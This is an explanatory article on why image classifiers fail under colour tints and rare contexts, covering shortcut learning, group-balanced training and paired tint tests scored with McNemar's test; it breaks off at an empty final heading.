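White-balance experiments change only the colours of an image. In practice several things change at once, and a study of rooftop solar panels tried to separate them. *Can We Reliably Improve the Robustness to Image Acquisition* (Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues, 2023) first reported the study, and *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues, 2024) extended the analysis. For thousands of installations in and around France, the researchers had images from both Google and IGN, the French mapping agency.

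They trained a ResNet-50 to recognise whether an image contains a solar panel, using Google images reduced to 20 centimetres per pixel, the same as IGN's. Then they changed one thing at a time:

| Test images | What changed | F1 | Share of panels found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Google, 20 cm per pixel | Nothing | 0.98 | 99% |
| Google, 10 cm per pixel | Resolution | 0.89 | 81% |
| Google, outside France | Geography | 0.98 | 99% |
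| IGN, 20 cm per pixel | Acquisition conditions | 0.46 | 32% |

Changing the image provider hurt the network's performance by far the most. The network missed 68% of the panels in IGN's images, although these showed the same roofs. Geography had no visible effect, but the foreign roofs were all close to France, so the test probably understates the effect of geography.

These results don't measure the effect of colour casts alone, because "acquisition conditions" covers the camera, exposure, processing and weather, and the two images can also have different dates. Kasmi and colleagues found that the network's answer changed more when the two images of a roof differed more in their coarse content, meaning structures larger than eight pixels (the correlation between similarity and change was −0.41). A uniform tint changes the coarse content, but so do differences in exposure and shadow.

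They also tested five remedies. Three, of which RandAugment did best, made random mixtures of changes to the training images, and the other two blurred away fine detail. These are the counts on IGN's images from the 2023 report, where the network with ordinary training scored 0.44:

| Training | Panels found, of 1,901 | False alarms, of 2,420 | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary, on Google images | 566 | 99 | 0.44 |
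| RandAugment (random mixed changes) | 707 | 140 | 0.51 |
| Blurring and random loss of detail | 896 | 306 | 0.58 |
| Blurring | 1,855 | 1,224 | 0.74 |
| Ordinary, on IGN images | 1,818 | 428 | 0.88 |

Blurring has the best F1 of the remedies, but it raises a false alarm on half the images without panels, so Kasmi and colleagues prefer blurring combined with random loss of detail. F1 is a poor guide here because a program that answered "panel" for every image would score 0.61, higher than their preferred method's score. That method raises accuracy only from 67% with ordinary training to 70%, while a network trained on IGN's own images reaches 88%.

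RandAugment's random changes, some of which alter colour, helped only a little. The experiment doesn't show whether this was because colour was a small part of the problem or because the changes poorly imitated the real difference between the providers.

### Colour and texture in land-cover maps

Willbo, Pirinen and colleagues (2024), in *Impacts of Color and Texture Distortions on Earth Observation Data*, found land-cover networks fairly robust to losing colour. They trained three segmentation networks on OpenEarthMap, a collection of 5,000 aerial and satellite images from 44 countries, then distorted one class at a time in the test images. For example, they turned all the trees grey, or shuffled the pixels within the trees to destroy the texture.

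Shuffling generally did more damage than removing the colour, but there were exceptions, particularly rangeland, which suffered as its images turned grey. Rangeland and trees were among the classes most affected by the distortions despite being among the most common in training, so having many training images did not protect a class.

A blue tint may still do harm, because it gives the classifier false colour evidence, whereas a grey image only lacks colour evidence. The grey road in the earlier example would be unchanged by a greyscale conversion and would keep its correct label. A tint also changes the surroundings of each class. Willbo and colleagues left these in their normal colours, and their networks relied heavily on them.

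OpenEarthMap and EuroSAT also differ in resolution. OpenEarthMap's pixels are 25 to 50 centimetres wide, so a tree has visible texture. At EuroSAT's 10 metres per pixel, a whole tree can fit inside one pixel, so a network probably has to rely more on colour.

### What a network loses by ignoring colour

Training a network on greyscale images would prevent all these errors, but it would also discard colour, which is real evidence about land cover. Suppose a pixel of dark woodland has values of 20 red, 45 green and 30 blue. Its brightness is 32, the same as the river's in the earlier example, so in greyscale that pixel would look exactly like a pixel of the river.

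Lengyel and colleagues showed that ignoring colour can lower accuracy. In their test, a network had to name both the digit and the colour of handwritten digits in three colours. An ordinary network got 71.6% right, and one given only greyscale images got 24.2%. This is an extreme case, because the task requires colour. On flowers, a more natural case, networks that ignored hue were steady under hue changes but missed some of the colours that distinguish one species from another.

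Their compromise was a layer that applies each filter in several versions with rotated hues. A network with this layer can recognise a shape in green after learning it in red, and still keeps information about the colour. It scored 91.4% on the digits, whose training set had many examples of some colours and few of others. Like hue jitter, however, these rotations leave grey unchanged, so they wouldn't directly help with a grey road that turns blue. *Learning Color Equivariant Representations* (2024) extends the idea to saturation. Its networks had lower error than the earlier design on six datasets with shifted colours, but performed only about as well as an ordinary ResNet.

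Training on varied colours can also reduce accuracy on the original images. When Afifi and Brown trained AlexNet with realistic colour casts on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes, its accuracy rose from 52.6% to 67.0% on images with synthetic casts but fell from 76.8% to 73.5% on the originals. Someone choosing by average accuracy would keep the original network unless casts affected more than about 19% of the images. Short training may explain part of the drop, since both networks had the same number of training steps although one had many more images to learn from. A smaller network trained with varied colours on CIFAR-10 gained a percentage point on the originals.

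Kihara and colleagues provide the best evidence that a network can use colour without depending on it. They trained versions of ResNet-34 on colour images from ImageNet, teaching each one to match both the correct labels and the probabilities produced by a second network, called the teacher. Some teachers were trained only on greyscale images, or on recordings from event cameras, which register changes in brightness but not colour.

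| Teacher | Accuracy in colour | Accuracy in greyscale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 73.9% | 62.4% |
| Trained on colour images | 74.7% | 63.0% |
| Trained on greyscale images | 74.6% | 69.5% |
| Trained on event-camera recordings | 69.7% | 64.6% |

Replacing the colour teacher with a greyscale one raised the student's accuracy on greyscale images by 6.5 points and lowered it on colour images by 0.1. The event-camera teacher's student was more than four points less accurate on colour images than a network trained the ordinary way, so the loss depends on the method. Each version was trained only once, but random variation is unlikely to explain a gap of 6.5 points. Both of these students also performed better than the ordinary network when the researchers rotated the hue of the whole image. Most ImageNet classes are objects with distinctive shapes, though, and a land-cover classifier may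 have fewer cues besides colour to use.

Satellites can also record light outside the visible range. Water is almost black in the near infrared, and clean air scatters very little light there, so a tinted road and a river should still look different. Benfenati and colleagues built a model that takes 12 bands, and its accuracy on questions about land cover fell by 4.5 points when they replaced the nine invisible or non-standard bands with their averages. But the model had been trained with those bands, and two larger models that saw only red, green and blue scored slightly higher than it did with all 12.

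A network can also compare colours within the image. In the example, the river has 15 units less green and 15 more blue than the dark wood, and the tint leaves these differences unchanged because it adds the same amounts to both. Filters that measure such differences between neighbouring pixels keep much of the colour evidence and are largely unaffected by an even tint. But this comparison requires at least two surfaces, and some EuroSAT images show only water or a single field.

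## Why does training leave a rare context behind, and what changes that?

A network could learn to allow for a blue tint by comparing colours within the image, but ordinary training may do little to encourage this. Training lowers the average loss, and a group with 3% of the images has only about 3% of the influence on that average at first.

### A small share of the loss

Sort the training images into groups, and let $q_g$ be the share of images in group $g$ and $L_g(\theta)$ the average loss on that group when the network's parameters are $\theta$. The loss that training minimises, and its gradient, are

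$$L(\theta)=\sum_g q_g\,L_g(\theta)\qquad\qquad \nabla L(\theta)=\sum_g q_g\,\nabla L_g(\theta)$$

An untrained network does about equally badly on every group, so if 3% of the images are tinted, they contribute about 3% of the loss and about 3% of the gradient used to update the parameters.

Their share of the pull changes as training goes on. With two labels and the usual cross-entropy loss, each image pulls on the network's output score with a strength of $1-p$, where $p$ is the probability that the network gives to the correct label. An image that the network already classifies confidently and correctly hardly pulls at all. Here is how a run might go, with invented numbers:

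| Stage | $1-p$, ordinary images | $1-p$, tinted images | Tinted share of the pull | Total pull, compared with the start |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 3% | 100% |
| Ordinary images partly learned | 0.10 | 0.55 | 15% | 23% |
| Ordinary images mostly learned | 0.02 | 0.60 | 48% | 7% |
| All training images fitted | 0.005 | 0.005 | 3% | 1% |

(The table adds up the strengths of the pulls and ignores their directions, so it leaves out any cancelling between images.)

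The tinted images end up with almost half of the pull without anyone reweighting them, and this sometimes partly corrects the problem. In the EuroSAT runs, the loss on tinted images kept falling after the overall training loss had levelled off. But by then the total pull is weak and progress is slow, and anyone watching the average may already have stopped training. As the last row shows, the tinted training images also stop exerting any pull once the network fits them, by whatever means, even if it would still get new tinted images wrong.

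### The background shortcut in Waterbirds

Waterbirds, with its birds pasted onto pictures of water or forest, shows what a network tends to learn while common images dominate the pull. In the training set, Sagawa and colleagues gave 95% of the birds of each kind the matching background:

| Group | Training images | Share | Would the background alone give the right label? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
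| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 73.0% | Yes |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 22.0% | Yes |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 3.8% | No |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 1.2% | No |

A classifier that used only the background, not the bird, would be right on 95% of these images. Shortcut learning means relying on a feature, such as the background here, that predicts the label in the training data but isn't what the label describes.

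The network seems to have learned the background first. After one pass through the training images, its average test accuracy was 93.8% and its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to what the background rule would score. After 300 passes, the average had risen 3.5 points to 97.3%, and worst-group accuracy had risen 53 points to 60.0%, the figures given earlier.

The background also helps predict the bird's type, as long as the mix of images stays the same. Among the training images with a land background, landbirds outnumber waterbirds by 62 to 1. Suppose the bird is partly hidden, and its visible shape favours "waterbird" by 10 to 1 (an invented figure). The combined odds are about 6 to 1 for "landbird", so "landbird" is the best guess on average, even though it is wrong for every waterbird on land that looks like this. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) proves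 that relying on a spurious feature can also improve a regression model's performance on data from the training distribution.

The network may still have learned to recognise the birds. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained networks on several versions of Waterbirds and then tested them on the same kinds of birds against plain grey:

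| Training images | Worst-group accuracy, normal backgrounds | Worst-group accuracy, grey background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Background matches the bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| Background matches in 100% | 38.4% | 94% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

Even the network trained without any mismatched backgrounds recognised the birds well once the background was removed. All four networks had been pretrained on ImageNet, which probably helped. Kirichenko and colleagues found that the network's score for an image was roughly the sum of a score for the bird and a score for the background. Suppose a gull scores +2 for "waterbird" and a forest scores −3. The total is −1, so the network labels the image "landbird" even though it recognised the gull.

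Removing a nuisance variable from the training images doesn't teach a network to ignore it. The network trained only on grey backgrounds had no background shortcut to learn, but it did poorly on normal backgrounds too.

### Right on every training image, wrong on new ones

After 300 passes through the training data, the network that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds classified every training image correctly, including all 56 waterbirds on land. Yet it misclassified 40% of new images in its worst group, a failure that could not be seen in its training accuracy.

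A large enough network can fit any training image by memorising it, using accidental details that no other image shares. It can therefore get every training image right in many ways, and Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020) argue in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations* that training favours the ways that require memorising fewer images.

Suppose there are 1,000 training images (the numbers are invented). Colour gives the right label for 970 of them and the wrong one for the other 30, which are tinted. We would like the network to use shape, but shape is harder to read at the images' resolution and gives the right label for only 900, tinted or not. A network that relies on colour has to memorise 30 images, while one that relies on shape has to memorise 100. If training favours less memorising, the network will rely on colour. A new tinted image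 of the same kind has different accidental details, so what the network memorised doesn't help, and colour gives the wrong label.

To test the idea, they trained networks of different widths to recognise blond hair in CelebA's portraits, weighting the groups equally. The narrowest network got 12.4% of its worst group wrong in training and 25.6% in testing. The widest networks made no training errors but got more than 60% of the worst group wrong in testing, even though their average accuracy was higher.

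The proof covers a much simpler case, a linear classifier with at least 2,000 majority images for every minority image. In simulations, increasing model size no longer reduced accuracy on the worst group once the groups were equal in size. So model size alone isn't the cause, and a large network trained on a better mix of images can do well on every group.

### Fifty networks that differ only in their random seed

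Waterbirds has a strong built-in shortcut. In many other datasets, several solutions fit the training images about equally well, and chance determines which one the network learns. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on ordinary held-out data but may behave differently elsewhere.

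In one experiment they trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet. The copies differed only in the random seed, the number that determines the starting parameters and other random choices in training. They then tested each copy on ordinary images and on images that a program had severely altered:

| Test images | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation between copies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 75.9% | 0.1 points |
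| Altered brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 points |
| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 points |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 points |
| Altered contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 points |

Nearly all the copies would have an accuracy between 75.7% and 76.1% on ordinary images, and between about 15% and 24% on pixelated images. A copy's accuracy on ordinary images did little to predict its accuracy on altered images, since the correlations were too weak to distinguish from zero.

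Pixelation, however, lowered the average copy's accuracy by 56 points, and no choice of seed would have recovered more than a few of them. The copies also differed much less on brightness, which is perhaps the closest of these changes to a colour cast. The experiment shows that networks with the same score can differ, but how much depends on the context.

D'Amour and colleagues found the same pattern with a change of camera. They trained ten models to detect eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random start of fine-tuning. The models' performance varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from training than on the standard test set. There were fewer of these photographs (287, against 3,712 in the standard set), but that didn't easily explain the extra variation.

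Researchers can also produce such models deliberately. In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022) trained several models at once and added a penalty whenever two of them responded to the same features. Three models for answering questions about pictures gave identical answers on most training and validation images while relying on different parts of the picture. They conclude that, without further assumptions, one can't identify the best model for unfamiliar data from accuracy on familiar data. Their conclusion is compatible with the straight lines that Miller and colleagues found, because these models are nearly tied on familiar data.

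### Choosing a model by its average

People usually train many models with different settings, check each one at several points in training, and keep the one with the highest average accuracy on validation images. If the leading candidates are nearly tied, this leaves accuracy on the rare context largely to chance. It can also be worse for the rare context than picking a model at random, if the settings that raise average accuracy lower accuracy there.

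Idrissi, Arjovsky and colleagues (2021), in *Simple data balancing achieves competitive worst-group-accuracy*, measured how much choosing settings by average accuracy lowers worst-group accuracy. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each of seven training methods, on two image datasets and two text datasets. With ordinary training, choosing by worst-group accuracy on the validation set gave a worst-group test accuracy of 73.5%, averaged over the four datasets. Choosing by average accuracy gave 57.9%. For the other methods, the drop ranged from 10 to 24 points.

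When Idrissi and colleagues chose the settings this way, ordinary training reached a worst-group accuracy of 85.5% on Waterbirds, far above the 60.0% from 2019. So part of the gap attributed to ordinary training comes from how people choose the settings and the stopping point. Idrissi and colleagues concluded that group labels matter most in the validation set.

Choosing between models by their accuracy in a rare context is easier with Waterbirds than usual, because its validation set has equal numbers of each bird on land and on water. A random validation set of 2,700 EuroSAT images would contain about 81 tinted ones, or about eight for each label, which is too few to separate similar models.

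### More images, or a different mix

The most direct remedy is to collect more images from the rare group, preferably from many different scenes. In the Waterbirds experiment by Kirichenko and colleagues, making the background match the bird only half the time raised worst-group accuracy from 73.8% to 91.9%, with no change to the training method. Collecting more images without regard to context doesn't have this effect. For example, doubling the number of ordinary images without adding tinted ones reduces the tinted share from 3% to about 1.5%.

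When new images aren't available, balanced sampling can change the mix of existing ones by weighting or repeating the rare images. If 3% of the images are tinted, each must count about 32 times as much as an ordinary one for the two groups to have equal influence. Undersampling instead discards images from the larger groups until all groups are the same size, which leaves 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds.

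Undersampling can work better than weighting the loss when a network is large enough to memorise its training images. Multiplying a loss by 32 has no effect once the loss is zero, and it doesn't change how many images the network has to memorise, whereas discarding images does. If we keep the 30 images in the invented example on which colour is misleading and 30 of the others, a network that relies on colour still has to memorise 30 images, but one that relies on shape now has to memorise only about 6.

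In their 2020 experiments on CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues trained a large network on 3.4% of the images, chosen to balance the groups. It misclassified 15.1% of the images in its worst group, compared with 25.6% for the best network trained on all the images with weighted examples. Average error was almost the same (11.1% and 11.3%).

With careful tuning the methods come closer together. These are the worst-group accuracies that Idrissi and colleagues found, with the standard deviation over five runs:

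| Training method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 85.5% ± 1.0 | 79.7% ± 3.7 |
| Balanced sampling by repetition | 87.6% ± 1.6 | 84.3% ± 1.8 |
| Undersampling | 89.1% ± 1.1 | 85.6% ± 2.3 |
| Group distributionally robust optimisation | 87.1% ± 3.4 | 86.9% ± 1.1 |

Undersampling was also the least sensitive to settings. Restricting the comparison to models trained with few safeguards against memorising lowered undersampling's worst-group accuracy by 1.5 points over the four datasets, and balanced repetition's by 12.

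The training groups don't have to be exactly equal in size. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) used a simplified mathematical model to calculate accuracy for 117,649 training mixes, giving each group equal weight in the test. Equal groups gave 92.1%, and a tenth of the mixes gave at least 91.8%. They then trained real networks on 343 mixes from each of four datasets, and many unequal mixes did about as well as the equal one. Some did better, though with 343 mixes per dataset, a few would probably do so by luck.

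They also derived a way to calculate which groups to enlarge first. On a synthetic version of Waterbirds, repeating images until the groups were equal changed worst-group accuracy from 37.6% to 36.6%. Repeating them according to the calculated mix raised it to 54.1%, and discarding images according to that mix raised it to 84.8%. Their figures for ordinary undersampling can't both be right, because the reported average over the groups (77.7%) is lower than the worst group's accuracy (83.7%).

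### Group distributionally robust optimisation

Balanced sampling fixes each group's influence in advance, but some groups are harder to learn than others. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, instead minimises the loss of whichever group is currently doing worst:

$$\min_\theta\ \max_g\ L_g(\theta)$$

Switching abruptly from one worst group to another makes training unstable, so Sagawa and colleagues use a gradual version. The program keeps a weight $w_g$ for each group. At each step it picks a group at random, picks an image from that group, calculates the loss $\ell$ on the image, and makes two updates:

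$$w_g\leftarrow w_g\,e^{\eta_w\ell}\ \text{(then rescale the weights to add up to 1)}\qquad\qquad \theta\leftarrow\theta-\eta_\theta\,w_g\nabla\ell$$

Here $\eta_w$ and $\eta_\theta$ are step sizes. A high loss raises a group's weight, so its images change the parameters more.

Here is one step by hand, with invented numbers. The classifier calculates

$$\text{score}=a\cdot\text{blueness}+b\cdot\text{darkness}$$

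and gives "river" a probability of $1/(1+e^{-\text{score}})$. At the moment $a=2$ and $b=1$. There are two groups, tinted and ordinary, each with a weight of 0.5, and the step sizes are $\eta_w=0.1$ and $\eta_\theta=1$. The program picks a tinted highway with blueness 1 and darkness −0.5.

1. The score is $2\times1+1\times(-0.5)=1.5$, so the probability of "river" is 0.818. The correct label, "highway", gets 0.182, and the loss is $-\log 0.182=1.70$.
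2. The tinted group's weight becomes $0.5\times e^{0.170}=0.593$. After rescaling, the weights are 0.542 for tinted and 0.458 for ordinary.
3. The gradient is the probability of "river" times the image's features, or $0.818\times(1,\,-0.5)=(0.818,\,-0.409)$.
4. The coefficients become $a=2-0.542\times0.818=1.56$ and $b=1+0.542\times0.409=1.22$.

The classifier now relies less on colour and more on brightness. The highway's score has fallen to 0.95, so the classifier still labels it "river", but more steps like this would correct the error. About half of the steps here use a tinted image, compared with only 3% in ordinary training.

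Group DRO has the same weakness as weighting. If the network fits every training image, every group's loss is close to zero, so the worst group has almost no loss left to reduce. On CelebA, group DRO with standard settings had a worst-group accuracy of 41.1%, the same as ordinary training. It needed regularisation, meaning restrictions that stop the network from fitting its training images perfectly. Worst-group accuracy reached 86.7% with a strong penalty on large parameters and 88.3% when training stopped very early. Applying the same penalty to ordinary training lowered worst-group accuracy to 37.8%, because the network then fitted the common groups and left more errors in the rare one.

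The method also needs a group label for every training image, but the labels can be rough. In another CelebA test, Sagawa and colleagues replaced the male and female labels with labels for lipstick and added four irrelevant traits. Group DRO still reached 78.9% accuracy on the worst of the original groups, so an approximate colour rule might be good enough to mark tinted satellite images.

### Retraining the last layer

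If a network already recognises the bird but gives the background too much weight, changing how it combines the two may be enough. In deep feature reweighting, Kirichenko and colleagues train a network in the ordinary way, freeze everything except the last layer, and fit a new last layer to a small set of images in which the groups are equal in size. The refit takes minutes because it is just logistic regression.

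The new last layer should be fitted to images the network hasn't trained on. When Wang and colleagues tested their own network on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy was 73.8% with a last layer fitted to balanced training images and 92.5% with one fitted to validation images. One likely reason is that the network has memorised the training images, so its features make them look easier to classify than new ones. The Waterbirds validation set also has more than twice as many waterbirds on land as the training set, which must account for some of the difference. On CelebA, whose smallest training group has 1,387 images, the gap was only 1.8 percentage points.

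Retraining the last layer can't supply features that the rest of the network lacks, which is presumably why it failed on EuroSAT. Kirichenko and colleagues found a similar limit using artificial images with a handwritten digit in the top half and a car or truck in the bottom half. A new last layer couldn't reliably identify the vehicle when the digit had predicted the label perfectly in training, but it could when the digit was misleading in just 1% of the training images. Even a few exceptions can be enough for a network to learn the right feature, though not enough to make it rely on that feature.

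There are also doubts about how well last-layer retraining works on less artificial data. In *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) applied it to medical data and found that it could improve accuracy on the worst group but left the model susceptible to spurious correlations.

### With and without group labels

Labelling every training image by group is expensive, so many newer methods try to do with fewer labels. Wang and colleagues compared published worst-group accuracies with those of their own method, ProME, in 2026:

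| Method | Group labels needed | Waterbirds | CelebA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary training | None | 74.9% | 46.9% |
| XRM, which infers groups, then group DRO | None | 88.1% | 89.1% |
| Just Train Twice | Validation images, to choose settings | 86.7% | 81.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | Validation images, to fit and choose | 92.9% | 88.3% |
| ProME | Validation images, to fit and choose | 93.1% | 89.3% |
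| Group DRO | Training images, and validation images to choose | 91.4% | 88.9% |

On these two datasets, methods without training labels now match group DRO. But only the ProME figures are new. The others come from studies that used different procedures, so differences of a point or two mean little.

Just Train Twice doesn't need training images to be labelled by context. It trains a network briefly, then trains a second one with the images the first got wrong repeated many times, on the assumption that most of those images contradict the shortcut. When Idrissi and colleagues tuned ordinary training just as thoroughly, Just Train Twice scored about the same on Waterbirds (85.6% against 85.5%) and lower on CelebA (75.6% against 79.7%).

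ProME splits the training images into two halves, according to how clearly each image's features match its own label rather than the other label. It trains the network to do equally well on both halves, then refits the last layer. Most of the improvement seems to come from the refitting. In a comparison of four variants on Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy varied by 12 points before refitting and by only about one point after it. ProME's lead over ordinary training followed by last-layer retraining is just 0.2 points on Waterbirds, though it is 8.6 points on a dataset of online comments.

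### The cost to average accuracy

Wang and colleagues report only worst-group accuracy, so their comparison doesn't show what the improvements cost on common images. Sagawa and colleagues reported both in 2019:

| Training method | Waterbirds, average | Waterbirds, worst group | CelebA, average | CelebA, worst group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 97.0% | 63.7% | 94.9% | 47.8% |
| Balanced sampling | 95.1% | 88.0% | 92.9% | 83.3% |
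| Group DRO | 93.5% | 91.4% | 92.9% | 88.9% |

On Waterbirds, group DRO lowers average accuracy by 3.5 points and raises worst-group accuracy by 28, but the groups differ greatly in size. On 10,000 images with the same mix of groups as the training set, a model trained the ordinary way would make 300 errors and one trained with group DRO would make 650. Only about 117 of those images would show a waterbird on land. If that is the worst group under ordinary training, the group DRO model would make about 32 fewer errors on it but 350 more overall.

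As with models A and B, whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the mix of images in use and how serious each error is. A smaller weight offers a compromise. If each tinted image counts five times instead of 32, the tinted group's share of the initial loss rises from 3% to 13%, and ordinary images keep most of their influence.

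## How does a context-change test expose the failure?

A context-change test varies the context while keeping the correct label fixed, and records how the model's answers change. The tester decides how many tinted images to include, so the tint can affect the score even if it is rare in ordinary data. D'Amour and colleagues describe such tests as checks on a contract, an explicit, falsifiable statement of how a model should behave. For a land-use classifier, the contract might be that a blue tint like the one in EuroSAT never changes the model's answer. They distinguish stratified, shifted and contrastive designs.

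### Stratified, shifted and contrastive tests

A stratified test sorts an existing test set by context and compares the groups. If $A_i$ is the context of image $i$, then

$$D_a=\{(x_i,y_i):A_i=a\}\qquad\qquad \text{gap}=\text{acc}(D_{\text{no tint}})-\text{acc}(D_{\text{tint}})$$

where $\text{acc}$ is the share of a group that the classifier gets right. Risser and colleagues ran a stratified test when they compared error rates on tinted and untinted rivers and highways. The images are all real, and the test costs almost nothing once somebody has labelled the groups. But the tinted images may differ in other ways too, so a gap doesn't prove that the tint is to blame, and a rare context supplies few images.

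A shifted test scores the model on images from a different distribution $P'$:

$$\text{acc}_{P'}(h)=\Pr_{(x,y)\sim P'}\left[h(x)=y\right]\qquad\qquad P'\neq P$$

The tester can collect new images, as in the study that tested a solar-panel detector on a second provider's pictures, or apply the same change to every image in the old test set and keep the labels. Newly collected images usually differ from the old ones in several ways at once. With either method, the whole test can consist of images from the new context, but the result is still an average and can conceal failures in smaller groups, as the original average did.

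A contrastive test compares the model's answers on matched versions of the same image. With $T$ for the change that adds a tint, the simplest measure is

$$\text{change rate}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[h(T(x_i))\neq h(x_i)\right]$$

Only the tint differs between the two versions of an image, so the tint must have caused any change in the classifier's answer. The tester can measure how often the answer changes without knowing the correct labels. But this rate measures the effect of an artificial tint, which may not match real haze, and it doesn't show how often haze occurs.

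The designs work well together because a contrastive test can establish that tint changes the classifier's answers, and a stratified test on real tinted images can show whether the effect is realistic in size.

### Building a realistic tint

Ready-made altered versions of EuroSAT exist. *From Local Geometry to Global Pseudo Labeling for Robust Positive Unlabeled Learning* uses one, EuroSAT-C, which adds noise, blur, simulated weather and digital artefacts to the test images. These alterations are general-purpose, so a test for the blue veil should use a tint built from the veil itself.

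EuroSAT has roughly 810 tinted images to learn from. The tester should set some aside for a final check and measure the tint on the others. Pairs are best for this. Sentinel-2 satellites return to the same place every few days, so it is often possible to find a clear picture of the ground in a tinted one. For each colour channel $c$, the tester can then fit a straight line

$$T(x)_c=a_c\,x_c+b_c$$

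where $x_c$ is a pixel's value in the clear picture and $T(x)_c$ is its predicted value in the tinted one. A straight line suits even haze, as in the earlier formula for light reaching a satellite, provided that the software used the same linear stretch for both pictures. Ordinary cameras need a more complicated formula, such as the one Afifi and Brown used.

If there are no clear pictures from nearby dates, the tester can compare tinted and untinted forest images and choose $a_c$ and $b_c$ so that the average and spread of each channel match. This is cruder, because the two sets of forests may differ in colour even without the tint.

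The next step is to vary the strength $s$ of the tint:

$$x(s)=x+s\,\left(T(x)-x\right)$$

At $s=0$ the image is unchanged, and at $s=1$ it has a typical real tint. The tint in the earlier examples added 5 units of red, 10 of green and 30 of blue, so at $s=0.5$ it would add 2.5, 5 and 15. The strongest tints in EuroSAT are a sensible upper limit, because failures under tints that never occur matter little.

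The test should start with untinted images that the classifier hasn't trained on. They should include all ten labels and come from as many different scenes as possible. All versions of an image should go through the same software, because EuroSAT's colour images are JPEG files and saving a JPEG again alters it slightly. If only the tinted version were saved again, the test would measure the combined effect of the tint and the extra compression.

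### Can people still recognise the land?

A strong tint can remove the evidence for the correct label. If a careful person can no longer tell the river from a road, it's unfair to count the classifier's error as a failure.

People should label the tinted images without seeing the classifier's answers. Each person should see only one version of an image, because anyone who has seen the untinted version will remember it. Some of the images should be untinted, because people will misread some of those too at 10 metres per pixel. If people can read an image without the tint but not with it, the tester should drop that image at every tint strength, so that the results at different strengths come from the same images. The tester should also report how many images they dropped, because dropping difficult images makes the test easier.

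Human judgement is an imperfect standard, because people and classifiers find different images hard. In experiments with a real camera, Baek, Park and colleagues found that the settings that worked best for a classifier sometimes produced pictures so light that people struggled to make out the subject (*Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, 2024).

### Five hundred images, with and without the tint

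Suppose 500 images pass the label check (these numbers are invented). The classifier gets 480 right before tinting. Tinting at strength 1 makes 60 of those wrong and 10 of the other 20 right, which leaves 430 correct.

Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal under Visual Perturbations*, sort such pairs into five outcomes:

| Outcome | Without tint | With tint | Images |
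| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retained correct answer | Right | Right | 420 |
| Harmful flip | Right | Wrong | 60 |
| Correction | Wrong | Right | 10 |
| Persistent error | Wrong | Wrong, same label | 6 |
| Changed error | Wrong | Wrong, different label | 4 |

Accuracy falls from 96% to 86%, a net loss of 50 correct answers (60 harmful flips minus 10 corrections). This drop understates how many images the tint affects, because the classifier's answer changes on 74 images.

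Recording the classifier's probabilities is also useful because, as Wei and colleagues point out, an answer can stay correct while its probability falls below the level a user would accept.

The new labels can help explain the errors. Suppose 41 of the 60 harmful flips are to "river" or "sea or lake". Only about a dozen would be if the wrong answers were spread evenly over the possible labels, so the classifier may be treating blue as a sign of water. The tester could check this by repeating the test with an equally strong orange tint. If orange produces just as many false water labels, the classifier is probably sensitive to colour changes in general.

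Suppose 8 of the 10 corrections are rivers that the classifier had mistaken for highways, and it now labels them correctly only because the tint made them bluer. These corrections would raise the score, but they would also be further evidence of the fault.

Here is how the results might look at several strengths:

| Strength | Images right | Accuracy | Became wrong | Became right | McNemar's statistic |
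| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 480 | 96.0% | | | |
| 0.5 | 468 | 93.6% | 14 | 2 | 9.0 |
| 1 | 430 | 86.0% | 60 | 10 | 35.7 |
| 1.5 | 371 | 74.2% | 122 | 13 | 88.0 |

### McNemar's test

The last column comes from a test that the statistician Quinn McNemar published in 1947. It uses only the images that switched between right and wrong. With $b$ for the number that became wrong and $c$ for the number that became right,

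$$\chi^2=\frac{(b-c)^2}{b+c}=\frac{(60-10)^2}{60+10}\approx35.7$$

If the tint were as likely to help as to harm, we would expect about 35 of the 70 switches to be harmful, give or take 4, but 60 were. The test statistic here is 35.7. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and one this high less than once in 100 million trials.

A paired test, which compares each image with a tinted copy of itself, usually needs fewer images than a comparison of separate tinted and untinted sets. With separate sets, one might contain harder images by chance, and the test would have to allow for that. Pairing removes this source of variation.

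The paired test has the greatest advantage when few answers switch. At strength 0.5, accuracy falls by only 2.4 points, with 14 answers switching from right to wrong and 2 from wrong to right. The coin-toss calculation gives a chance of about 4 in 1,000 of a split at least that uneven. With two separate sets of 500 images, the same drop would be only 1.7 standard errors and could easily be luck. Matching the paired test would take about 1,500 images in each set, compared with about 610 at strength 1, where many more answers switch.

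McNemar's test assumes that the images are independent, but tiles from the same scene are not, so the tester should also resample whole scenes. Versions of one image tinted at three different strengths are not independent either. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026), a study of models that combine images with retrieved text, handles a similar problem by resampling whole images, which keeps all the questions about one image together.

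### What the ordinary average would show

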